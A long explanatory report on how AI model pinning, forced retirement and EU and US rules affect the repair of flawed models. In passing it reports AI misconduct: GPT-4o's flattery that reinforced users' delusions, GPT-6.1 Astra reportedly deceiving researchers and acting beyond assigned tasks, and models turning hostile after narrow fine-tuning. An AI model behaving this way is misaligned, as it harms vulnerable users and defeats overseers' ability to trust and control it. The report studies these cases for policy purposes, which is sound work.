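| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 days | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 days | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 days | 59% |
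| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 days | 97% |
| OpenAI Assistants API | 365 days | 13% |

Nearly everyone left the GPT-4 vision preview late, despite six months' notice. Late moves were far less common for the Assistants API, which had a year's notice, but it was a programming interface rather than a model, and developers had to rewrite code to leave it, which may have led them to plan ahead. Counting each commit separately, Kim found that the odds of a late move fell by roughly three-quarters when the notice was about 2.7 times as long. Comparing the 13 retirements as wholes gives weaker evidence, because the pattern could arise by chance about one time in 17. Longer notice probably helps, but the study doesn't show that a year's notice would work as well for an ordinary model as it did for the Assistants API.

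### Inattention more than freezing

Most of these developers were probably not deliberately keeping the old model to avoid revalidation. A developer doing that would have no reason to wait until after the shutdown to switch, because the model stops working then.

The code changes also suggest that revalidation did not cause most developers' delays. The median migration added six lines of code for simple applications that only send prompts. Only 4.5% of the commit messages mentioned an evaluation or a set of regression tests, and 11% of the changes added any kind of check, though developers may have tested the new model without recording it.

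Popularity and experience didn't make much difference either. Projects with over 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, moved late about as often as projects with none. Kim found 85 projects that went through at least two retirements, and 73% of their first moves were late, as were 73% of their later moves.

In 14 of 180 genuine migrations, developers didn't notice the failure because the application had hidden the error. For example, one program for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

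Pinning itself seems to have caused few of the breakdowns. The readers named a pinned snapshot as the cause in six of the 118 genuine migrations on which both agreed. They agreed less often on this question than on the others, so Kim treats six as a minimum.

These open-source projects do not represent large companies. Many are hobbies or experiments, while a bank would normally keep its code private and have staff to watch for retirement notices. The search also missed developers who changed models without naming the old one, and those who abandoned their projects. Most importantly for the question of freezing, it measured when developers reacted to a retirement, not how long they had kept a model with a known flaw before the provider announced the retirement.

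### Do old snapshots carry known flaws?

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they retire models as "safer and more capable" ones arrive. That implies that older models are less safe in some respects, but it doesn't identify a flaw in a model that a particular customer kept using.

GPT-4o is the clearest candidate. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the share of flattering answers had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% on prompts designed to provoke them. Flattery can be dangerous when a user is deluded or unwell. According to VentureBeat, one critic argues that GPT-4o's training made it especially prone to flattering users, mirroring their emotions and reinforcing delusions. Fortune (2026) reports that by GPT-5.2, OpenAI had added guardrails to detect possible health concerns and discourage users from forming social relationships with the model.

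When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it left the model available to developers and said nothing would change for them (OpenAI, 2026). Two GPT-4o snapshots from 2024 will remain on sale until January 2027, about 17 months after OpenAI reported that GPT-5 flattered users less. A developer could therefore keep using a model with a known weakness long after a better one was available.

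This is weak evidence of harm from pinning. OpenAI's test used prompts chosen to provoke flattery, and the result may not apply equally to every GPT-4o snapshot. Flattery is also unlikely in some uses, such as extracting dates from invoices. Most importantly, there is no evidence that developers who kept GPT-4o knew about the weakness and stayed because retesting was too expensive.

### The update that made GPT-4o worse

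An update to GPT-4o also provides a strong argument for pinning. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated the version in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users excessively and endorse bad ideas. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it started restoring the previous version.

OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signal that limited flattery. The new version had done well in the company's automated tests and in trials with a small group of users. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. More revalidation of the same kind might therefore have missed the problem.

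Developers who had pinned GPT-4o avoided this update. The fixed snapshots on OpenAI's retirement schedule date from May, August and November 2024, so none could contain a change made in April 2025. Developers using "chatgpt-4o-latest", an alias that followed the version in ChatGPT, would have received the update if OpenAI applied it there before withdrawing the update. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists the alias as retired in February 2026.

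Airlines that had been slow to install version L104 on their A320s were protected in the same way. But pinning a model also preserves its old flaws, and the developer usually can't know whether these will matter more than the new flaws that pinning avoids.

### Fixes that leave the weights alone

Providers can correct some behaviour without replacing the model. They can change the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user's message. They can also add a *classifier*, a separate model that checks requests or answers and blocks dangerous ones. A simpler filter might look for forbidden words. The model's underlying tendency remains after any such fix, and a user may find wording that gets past a classifier or filter.

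These measures are fast because the provider can apply them to every customer at once. OpenAI's new instructions reached ChatGPT users before the company had restored the old model. A developer who calls a pinned model can often make a similar change by adding instructions to the application's prompt. The application still needs retesting, since new instructions can change answers to unrelated questions.

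A provider can still change some of the software it runs around a pinned model. Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration behind a model's name, but it may update the safety classifiers, the request routing system, and the code that picks each word from the model's predictions. It says these updates occasionally cause "minor differences" in behaviour and are the most likely explanation when a previously stable model starts to behave differently.

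A change that is minor for most customers can be a serious regression for one of them. Suppose a poison-control centre has tested an assistant that answers nurses' questions about overdoses. If the provider tightens its classifier to block requests for self-harm methods, the assistant may start refusing some of the nurses' legitimate questions. The model's name hasn't changed, so the centre has no obvious signal that it should test again.

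A fix outside the weights weakens a pin, though much less than replacing the model does. This is a reasonable tradeoff for a serious danger, because otherwise every pinned application stays exposed until its owner upgrades. Providers could reduce the disruption by publishing a dated list of changes to classifiers and routing, and by letting customers test stricter settings before they take effect. The FDA expects similar notices from device makers with approved change plans. A provider might have to keep some details secret about classifiers that block dangerous requests, but it could still announce that a change had happened.

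### Forced retirement as a remedy

Retirement removes an old model's flaws from every product that depends on it, including those whose owners would never have upgraded. No customer can postpone the change forever because of its cost. In the model of release intervals, the provider sets an upper limit on *T*.

But providers don't set that limit based on how dangerous a model is. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones, and OpenAI has given declining use as a reason for some retirements. A seriously flawed model can therefore stay on sale because it is popular, while a company using a harmless old model has to pay for unnecessary revalidation.

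Short notice also makes careful revalidation difficult. Tursio's first migration took about two months, which is all the notice Anthropic guarantees. Even its faster method takes about two weeks, which is all the notice Google gave for Gemini 4 Argon. Kim found that in the week after Anthropic shut down Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Opus 4.1, the number of fixes was 25 times the earlier weekly average. Developers rushing to repair a broken product are more likely to skip tests.

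The replacement may also be worse for a particular job. In *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one developer complained that only a retiring Gemini 2.5 model did a task in their app reliably, and said a newer one invented information 90% of the time. This is one person's report, but it fits the measured regressions between models. Ted Sanders of OpenAI said in April 2025 that it was "impossible to prevent regression" in every use (quoted in Willison, 2025). He said OpenAI generally did not want to force developers to swap models every few months.

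OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then brought it back within days after users complained (Willison, 2025). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. On 29 January 2026, the company announced that it would remove the model in 15 days. Only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o each day, which Fortune estimates could mean about 100,000 people. Some described an emotional bond with the model and found GPT-5.2 colder, partly because of its new guardrails.

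A critic in VentureBeat's report saw users' attachment to GPT-4o as a sign of its flaw, since people will want to keep a model that is too good at pleasing them. That may be true of some users, but others had told OpenAI they needed time to move creative work to another model, and their preference for GPT-4o is not evidence that it harmed them.

Customers with enough money or expertise can sometimes avoid forced model retirement. OpenAI says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity and keep a model after its shutdown date. Others can switch, as Verint did, to a model with published weights, which they can run for as long as they like. If providers retire models too quickly, more companies may do the same, and then no provider can force them to replace a flawed version. This seems uncommon so far. Only about 8% of the migrations in Kim's study changed provider, and most of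 the rest stayed with the provider that had retired the model.

A better policy would set the retirement deadline according to how serious the flaw is. Providers could give a year's notice for ordinary retirements and withdraw a model within days if it proved seriously dangerous, an exception that OpenAI's policy already allows. They could also let customers test the version that requests will be redirected to, so that customers could see what broke while the old model was still available.

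Many developers apparently move late because they didn't know the shutdown date or forgot it, so they need a simpler remedy. Emails about the date can go to a contractor who has left. Kim suggests putting a warning in the model's replies to the application and having developers' tools check model names against the list of retirements. OpenAI already lets software look up a model's shutdown date. A company that used this check could start testing months earlier, though it would still have to pay for the tests.

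## European law and AI systems whose design stays unchanged

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, could encourage companies to keep old versions of some products in use. "High-risk" systems that are already on sale when the Act's strictest rules take effect are exempt from those rules until their design changes significantly. A company that fixes a known flaw in such a system may therefore lose the exemption.

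Some systems are high-risk because of how people use them. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device or a lift. The *provider*, usually the company that develops and sells the system, must manage its risks, check the training data for bias, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and achieve suitable accuracy. It must show all this in a *conformity assessment* before it sells the system.

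### Exempt until the design changes

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It also moved the cut-off date for the exemption in Article 111(2) of the Act, which had been 2 August 2026 for every high-risk system.

| Kind of system | Exempt if on the market before | Exemption ends |
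|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 | When the design changes significantly |
| Regulated products and their safety components | 2 August 2028 | When the design changes significantly |
| Either kind, if intended for public authorities | The same dates | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

For a system sold only to private companies, the exemption has no end date. The Act's outright bans, such as the one on social scoring, still apply to old systems. Otherwise the exemption is very broad. As worded, it also frees providers from the Act's duty to monitor their systems after sale, which gives them less reason to look for flaws.

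The exemption also covers copies that the provider has not yet sold. EU product law normally applies to each unit separately, so a unit sold in 2029 would have to meet the rules of 2029. But under Recital 39 of the amending regulation, a provider that lawfully sold one unit before the cut-off may keep selling others of the same "type and model", with no new certificate, until it changes the design. A company could therefore sell an unchanged 2027 hiring tool to new private customers in 2035. Recitals, which explain the law in its preamble, guide courts but do not bind them as articles do. It is also unclear what counts as a "unit" of software that customers use over the internet.

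A significant change after the cut-off ends the exemption, and the provider must then meet all the relevant high-risk requirements, including those unrelated to the change. American law on medical device security is similar. An old device comes under section 524B only when its maker files for a change that needs review.

Changes made before the cut-off (December 2027 or August 2028) do not count, so providers have a reason to finish repairs by then. They have a reason to stop making repairs only afterwards.

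There are good arguments for such an exemption. The European Commission's *Recital 177* lists the exemption's aims as legal certainty, time to adapt and continuity for users. Without it, companies might have to withdraw useful products on the day the rules took effect. A redesign is also a sensible time to require compliance, because the provider is testing the product anyway.

### A hiring tool with a known bias

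Suppose a company starts selling a CV-ranking tool to private employers in 2026. In August 2028 it discovers that the tool ranks applicants from ethnic minorities below other equally qualified applicants. It plans to replace the tool in August 2031.

Retraining the model and testing the result would cost €60,000. Leaving the bias in place would cost the company €100,000 a year in lost customers and complaints. If the repair ended the exemption, the company would have to spend €400,000 to meet the high-risk requirements and €50,000 a year to keep meeting them.

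| Choice | Cost to the company over three years |
|---|---|
| Leave the bias in place | €300,000 |
| Repair it and keep the exemption | €60,000 |
| Repair it and lose the exemption | €610,000 |

The company would repair the tool if it were sure of keeping the exemption, and leave it unchanged if it were sure of losing the exemption. If it is unsure, the repair is worthwhile only if the chance of losing the exemption is below about 44%, where the expected cost reaches €300,000. The risk of a fine for guessing wrong would lower that threshold. Unclear rules can therefore prevent a repair that the law would have allowed. These sums exclude the harm to applicants whom employers wrongly reject.

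With a final deadline, the company would instead save money by acting immediately. If the tool were intended for public authorities, the company would have to comply by August 2030 anyway. Repairing the bias and complying at once would still cost €610,000. Waiting until 2030 would cost €710,000, which covers two years of losses from the bias, the same repair, the €400,000 and one year of upkeep.

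The incentive to freeze a design is also weaker when the provider expects to keep improving the product for a long time, because complying is mostly a one-off expense that can be spread over many improvements. Freezing is most likely for products that bring in little money or will soon be replaced.

To find and correct this bias, the company would probably need data on applicants' ethnic origin, which EU privacy law protects especially strictly. A new Article 4a of the AI Act lets providers use such data when no other data would do, with safeguards such as restricting access and deleting the data after the correction. It is less clear whether a provider can rely on Article 4a for a system that is otherwise exempt from the Act.

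The AI Act's effect on whether providers leave their systems' designs unchanged is still only a prediction. The high-risk rules do not yet apply, so no company has had to choose between repairing a system and keeping its exemption. Useful evidence could start to appear in 2028 if researchers compare how quickly providers fix similar flaws in exempt systems and in systems that already comply.

### What counts as a substantial modification

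Article 111(2) of the AI Act refers to "significant changes" in a system's design without defining them. Recital 177 treats the term as equivalent to "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change to a system already on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. Recital 128 gives a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

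A system that has already passed an assessment needs a new one after a substantial modification. The European Commission's *Article 43* exempts changes to systems that keep learning after they go on sale, if the provider determined those changes at the first assessment and described them in its technical records. This resembles the change plans that the FDA approves for medical devices. But providers of hiring systems assess their own products, so nobody outside the company has to approve the plan.

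Exempt systems fit this definition badly. A hiring tool from 2026 may never have had a conformity assessment, so its provider has no list of planned changes to rely on. Whether a change "affects" compliance is also hard to decide when the tool never had to meet the requirements. The provider could voluntarily carry out a full assessment that includes a plan for later changes, but it would then have paid most of the cost that the exemption saves.

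A planned change to one AI system can impair another that relies on its output. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) describes a hypothetical hospital where one system estimates each patient's surgical risk and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward after surgery. The provider of the first system retrains it under a plan and makes it more accurate for elderly patients. Because the risk scores now have a different meaning, the alarm system may perform worse, although it has not been changed. Neither system has undergone a substantial modification, so the Act may not require anyone to reassess the combination.

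### Bug fixes, retrained models and new base models

A June 2026 analysis by the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, is the most detailed attempt so far to apply the definition to ordinary updates. It uses the example of a retailer that screens applicants for entry-level jobs with a high-risk tool. The table applies CERRE's reasoning to five changes, of which the first and third are additional examples. In all five, the provider is assumed not to have planned the change in its first assessment.

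| Change | Substantial? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting code that misreads dates on CVs | Probably not | It restores the intended behaviour |
| Routine retraining on the latest year of applications | Unclear | The data are of the same kind, but results may shift between groups |
| Retraining to remove a known bias | Unclear | It deliberately changes how the tool treats different groups |
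| Replacing the underlying language model | Likely if accuracy changes significantly | Many answers may change at once |
| Adding analysis of candidates' videos | Very likely | It adds a function and a new kind of data |

Whether a bias repair ends the exemption depends on whether a change that only improves compliance "affects" it. The Commission's 2022 *Blue Guide* to EU product law treats software updates as maintenance if they do not affect compliance, and its test for changes is whether they create a new hazard or raise the level of risk. By that test, a repair that reduces bias and makes nothing else worse should not end the exemption. But CERRE also suggests that guidelines could count any change that significantly affects bias or robustness as one that ends it. Under such a rule, a more successful repair would be more likely to lose the exemption. The FDA's rule for medical devices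 already has this effect.

A test based on added risk would fit the purpose of the law better, but it would not spare the provider much work. Retraining can damage performance that nobody meant to change, as the chest X-ray experiments showed, so the provider would have to check the tool's results for every group before it could claim that the repair had reduced risk without adding any.

A provider could also lose the exemption by making a fix outside the model, such as adding a filter to avoid retraining. CERRE's list of changes that may alter a system's risks includes new input and output filters, revised system prompts and changes to human oversight. Telling customers about the bias and advising them to check the rankings would not change the design.

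A customer that substantially modifies a vendor's high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. In one of CERRE's cases, a retailer uses vendor-supplied controls to adjust the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. It is unclear whether this is a substantial modification, so a retailer trying to compensate for a known bias might leave the settings alone.

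Tools built on a hosted language model may not be able to stay unchanged, because providers retire old models. A hiring tool that depends on such a model will eventually have to switch to another, which could end its exemption even if the old version worked well. The exemption could therefore favour products that are easier to keep unchanged, such as those built on a model whose weights the company can store and run itself.

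CERRE warns against a definition of "substantial modification" so broad that it "discourages providers and deployers from improving their systems", and thinks routine updates should normally fall outside it. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the members that gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared, and companies like these would benefit from a narrow definition. To prevent abuse of a narrow definition, the paper also considers a periodic check on whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification. The FDA achieves something similar by requiring manufacturers to compare each new version with the one it last cleared.

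### Guidelines still in preparation

The Commission has yet to settle these questions. Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that it released draft guidelines on high-risk systems in May 2026. They had been due by 2 February. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) write in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the draft covers only which systems are high-risk and leaves their providers' duties for later. In June, CERRE described the guidelines on substantial modification as still in preparation, and no draft seems to have appeared since.

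The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives little guidance in the meantime. It states that changes to evolving systems generally have no legal consequences, but that a substantial modification may require a new assessment. It also still gives August 2026 as the cut-off for the exemption.

Technical standards are late too. Providers that follow the EU's official standards can presume that they meet the matching requirements, which makes compliance cheaper and more predictable. By October 2026 only one such standard, on quality management, had appeared, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that European Parliament researchers keep up to date. Until the others arrive, a provider can hardly estimate what losing the exemption would cost, which gives it a reason to delay design changes.

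### What happened with older medical devices

The EU has used this kind of exemption before. Its Medical Devices Regulation replaced older directives in May 2021, but manufacturers could keep selling devices certified under the old rules until May 2024, only if they made no significant changes to the design or intended purpose. In 2023, when too few devices had new certificates, the EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for others. To qualify for the extension, manufacturers generally had to have applied for a new certificate by May 2024.

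National regulators and the Commission published joint guidance on which changes were significant, with a flowchart and examples for software. It generally did not treat security updates, or corrections of errors that posed no safety risk, as significant. A device could lose its old certificate if its algorithm changed or it gained a new diagnostic function. The guidance also exempted corrective action that a national authority had assessed and accepted, so a manufacturer could repair a serious flaw under supervision and keep its certificate. Without this exception, the rules could have discouraged repairs of the most dangerous errors. Article 111(2) contains no exception for such repairs.

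Manufacturers had a motive to postpone improvements. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, writes in its guide to conformity assessment that approval of a medical device in Spain used to take 6 to 12 months on average and has been reaching 18. An improvement that ended the old certificate could have kept a device off the market for that long. There seems to be no published count of improvements held back for this reason, and one would be difficult to make because manufacturers rarely announce updates they decided not to release. Researchers could instead compare the update histories of similar devices with old and new certificates, although the comparison could be skewed if manufacturers moved the products they cared about most to new certificates first.

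The medical device precedent is an imperfect guide to the AI Act. Every old medical device must eventually get a new certificate or leave the market, so a manufacturer can postpone an improvement only for a limited time. The AI Act sets no such limit for private-sector systems. But hiring tools do not need an outside body's approval, so their providers would not have to wait in a queue. Their main obstacle would be the cost of complying for the first time.

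### Laws that encourage repairs

Two other new EU laws give manufacturers reasons to keep products up to date. The Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It treats software, including AI, as a product. EU countries must apply it to products that go on sale or into service after 9 December 2026.

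A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. Under the new directive, this defence fails if the product became defective because it lacked a software update needed to keep it safe and supplying that update was within the manufacturer's control. The directive makes withholding safety updates more expensive, though it does not oblige anyone to issue them. If the owner fails to install a safety update that the manufacturer offered, the manufacturer is generally not liable for the result.

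Unlike under recital 39, the date of sale matters under the directive. Suppose a company designs an AI safety component for lifts in 2026 and sells another unit in 2029. That unit can be exempt from the AI Act because its design is old, but the directive should still apply because the unit is new. The company may therefore have to pay compensation if a missing update leads to an injury.

The Cyber Resilience Act is stricter but covers only security. Manufacturers of software and connected devices must deal with vulnerabilities without delay, normally for at least five years, and must supply security updates separately from new features where technically feasible. Separate updates help to keep manufacturers from leaving known security flaws in place, because they can repair a flaw without also releasing changes that need more extensive tests. Most duties start on 11 December 2027, but manufacturers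 must already report exploited vulnerabilities, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*.

Products placed on the market before 11 December 2027 are exempt from most of the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements, though not its reporting duty, until they are substantially modified. Under the Act's preamble, a security update that reduces risk and leaves the intended purpose unchanged does not normally count as a substantial modification. The Commission's guidance of July 2026 also addresses the definition and includes 67 practical examples across the law as a whole. CERRE recommends that the AI Act's guidelines adopt this method. A statement like the preamble's, covering repairs that reduce bias or improve safety, would remove much of the doubt facing providers of exempt AI systems.

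Neither law would do much about the biased hiring tool. The Product Liability Directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of personal data files, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. The Cyber Resilience Act covers weaknesses that attackers could exploit, and ordinary bias is not such a weakness. The Act also excludes medical devices, which have their own rules, and many services that run entirely over the internet.

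European equality law indirectly puts more pressure on the hiring tool's provider. Employers may not discriminate by ethnic origin when they recruit, no matter how old their software is. An employer that learns of the bias risks a claim from rejected applicants, so it has good reason to demand a repair or stop using the tool. That would raise the provider's cost of doing nothing. In the example, if the provider expected to lose more than about €203,000 a year instead of €100,000, it would save money by repairing the tool, even if it lost the exemption. But employers can press for a repair only if they know about the bias, and applicants rarely see how a tool ranked them.

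## Frontier models and the changes that call for a new safety review

The biased hiring tool would fall under European rules for particular uses of AI. The AI Act has separate rules for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, and California has its own law for them. Neither requires a regulator to approve such a model before release. The developer reviews its own model and reports what it finds, so the question is which later changes require it to do both again.

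### When the EU Code requires a new assessment

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of such models can show that they meet their duties under the Act by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

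Before a release, the developer tests the model for risks such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control. If it finds the risks unacceptable, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again. It then explains its decision to the EU's AI Office in a *Model Report*.

The developer must update that report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has "materially undermined" its case for accepting the risks. Serious incidents can provide such grounds, as can better tests that cast doubt on the old results. The grounds can also be that the model's abilities or tendencies "have changed or will change materially, such as through further post-training", meaning training after the main run. Giving a model new tools can count too, even if its weights stay the same.

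If the developer deliberately makes a change that calls for an update, the new report and a full assessment "need to be completed before the change is made available on the market". In other cases, the developer has a "reasonable amount of time" to complete them.

A developer might discover that users can prompt its model to help with cyberattacks, and retrain it to refuse. The retraining seems to strengthen the case for accepting the model's risks, but it could still call for a new assessment, because the Code's example of changed tendencies doesn't distinguish between better and worse ones. A cautious developer would finish the full assessment before deploying the retrained model, and would keep the old one in service until then, perhaps behind a temporary filter.

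Leaving the model unchanged would not avoid the assessment, because the discovery may have undermined the original case. If the risks have become unacceptable, the developer must restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and reassess it. The developer of a dangerous model therefore has less reason to leave it unchanged under the Code than the provider of an old hiring tool has under the AI Act's exemption. The Code does little about ordinary flaws, such as miscalculated refunds, that create no systemic risk.

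The Code also gives "at least 20 business days", or about four weeks, as an example of an appropriate testing period for most risks and test methods. This is not a fixed minimum, and the developer does not have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that still hold. The developer may send its report to the AI Office up to 15 business days late if the office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim report straight away. It must still finish the assessment before it releases the change, and the Code has no emergency route for urgent retraining.

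Going back to an earlier version should be quicker if the developer has already assessed it and the assessment is still valid. Airbus had this advantage when it told airlines to reload the A320's previous software.

### Lighter treatment for similar models

The Code reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference must generally have passed a full assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. For each risk, the new model has to meet three conditions:

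- The developer foresees no materially different way for the model to cause harm.
- Its scores on quick benchmark tests are "all lower than or equal to" the reference model's, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

A model that qualifies does not need testing by outside evaluators. If it qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the report updates that the Code otherwise requires every six months for the developer's most capable models. But the Code still requires a full assessment before a deliberate change that calls for an updated report.

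These conditions suit narrow repairs better than general upgrades, because a developer that adds new abilities in the same release as a repair may lose the lighter treatment. Developers therefore have good reason to release safety fixes separately, as the Cyber Resilience Act requires for security updates where feasible.

The lighter treatment is hardest to get for the most serious flaws. A model cannot serve as the reference if there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable, so a developer that finds a dangerous flaw in its current model may be unable to use that model as the reference for the repaired version. The developer would need another safe model that is at least as capable, which may not exist if the flawed model is the company's most advanced.

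Even so, Siméon Campos, who co-wrote *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025), calls the clause "pretty broad ranging" in the talk *The EU Code of Practice*.

It is too early to know whether the Code delays fixes. The AI Office could not enforce the rules behind it until 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The office sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

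### Customers who retrain someone else's model

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that retrains another developer's model takes on a provider's duties if the retraining significantly changes how general or capable the model is, or how much systemic risk it poses. The Commission generally presumes such a change if the retraining uses "more than one-third of the original model's training compute", according to its *General FAQ*. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach that level.

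For example, if the original training took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a customer would have to use more than 10²⁶, ten times the amount at which the AI Act presumes a whole model poses systemic risk. If the customer does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold for such a model falls to a third of 10²⁵, according to the law firm Freshfields. That would be 30 times lower in this example.

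The threshold does not apply to the original developer. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that the developer's own further training never creates a new model under the guidelines, although the Code's rules on updating reports still apply. A customer that crosses the threshold has duties only for its modification.

Customers can therefore repair a flaw in a model without taking on much new regulation. They can also make the model worse with equally little regulation, because the amount of computing used is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour will change.

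### California's transparency report

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report for a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model," as quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Developers can publish the report when they release the model, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), so the law adds work but no waiting period. A small fix would not normally be a substantial modification, but retraining that changes how a model handles dangerous requests could be harder to classify.

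| Rule | Change that triggers it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | A deliberate change that materially undermines the case for accepting the risks | Full assessment and updated report before release |
| EU guidelines | A customer's retraining that uses over a third of the original computing | The customer takes on a provider's duties for its modification |
| SB 53 | A substantial modification | Public report by the time of release |

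### Developers' own rules

The Code leaves many decisions about smaller updates to the developer. Each developer must list in its safety framework the points at which it will run lighter tests, such as after a certain amount of time or training. The developer can change the framework, but it must record the reasons and show the new version to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it.

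The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI issued between April and September 2025. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, called for a comprehensive assessment if a model was notably more capable than the last one the company had fully assessed, or once six months' worth of further training and similar improvements had built up. Under such a rule, a single safety fix would rarely need a comprehensive assessment, but a long series of small changes eventually would.

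Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI explained in July 2026 how its safety work fits the Code. For models covered by the Code, a developer that follows it can add its own tests but cannot skip the full assessment when a deliberate change requires one.

### Bills that would let officials block a release

Members of the US Congress have proposed stronger controls, but none was law in early December 2026. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published that month in Transformer. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a separate draft from September that would let officials block models they consider unsafe.

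Such a law's effect on repairs would depend on what counts as a release. If every retrained version needed approval, a developer with a finished fix would have to leave the flawed version in service, restrict it or withdraw it while officials decided. If approval covered the model and its later fixes, the developer could install the fix at once. Congress could also let developers install urgent fixes first and submit them for review within a set period, much as FedRAMP did for major versions of encryption modules.

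The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the House in July, relied more on transparency, independent audits and incident reports. It also included an emergency authority, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Letting officials act in an emergency would not by itself give developers a faster way to release a repair.

Another proposal would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, evaluate models before release, but would let the developer go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the requirement would then be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. This is a serious weakness for a new model with dangerous abilities. A deadline makes more sense for a narrow fix to a model already in use, because without one an understaffed agency would prolong the harm from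 the flaw.

### The model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. In internal tests, the model had reportedly disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

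The decision left GPT-6 Astra, launched earlier that month, in service with whatever flaws it had. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*.

No public evidence shows that GPT-6.1 Astra would have fixed any particular flaw in GPT-6 Astra. No regulator had required OpenAI to cancel the new model, but the reported test results suggest that it could have brought serious problems of its own, so the cancellation may well have protected customers. Still, a safety standard that applies only to new models can keep a worse existing model in service.

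Suppose an old model acts without permission in two of every 1,000 tasks and its successor in one. If the company's limit is one in 2,000, the successor fails, even though it would cause half as many incidents as the old model for the same number of tasks. But customers might trust the more capable successor with three times as many tasks, in which case incidents would rise from 2,000 a month on one million tasks to 3,000 on three million. GPT-6.1 Astra was supposed to be much better at working without human help, so comparing only error rates could have been misleading.

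A developer that rejects a new model should run the same tests on the version its customers already use. If that version also fails, the developer can restrict it or add safeguards while preparing a better replacement. The Code supports this approach because it allows a developer to keep offering a model only if the model's risks are acceptable.

### How much review a fix needs

Retraining a model for a narrow purpose can change its behavior in unrelated areas. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security holes. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. When the researchers changed the training requests to explain that the insecure code was for a security class, the effect largely disappeared.

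The researchers trained the model on bad examples, so the experiment does not show how often a real safety fix would go wrong. But it does show that testing only the behaviour a developer meant to change can miss serious damage elsewhere. The training also used a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to reach the EU's one-third threshold. The OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users is closer to ordinary practice, and it passed the company's automated tests.

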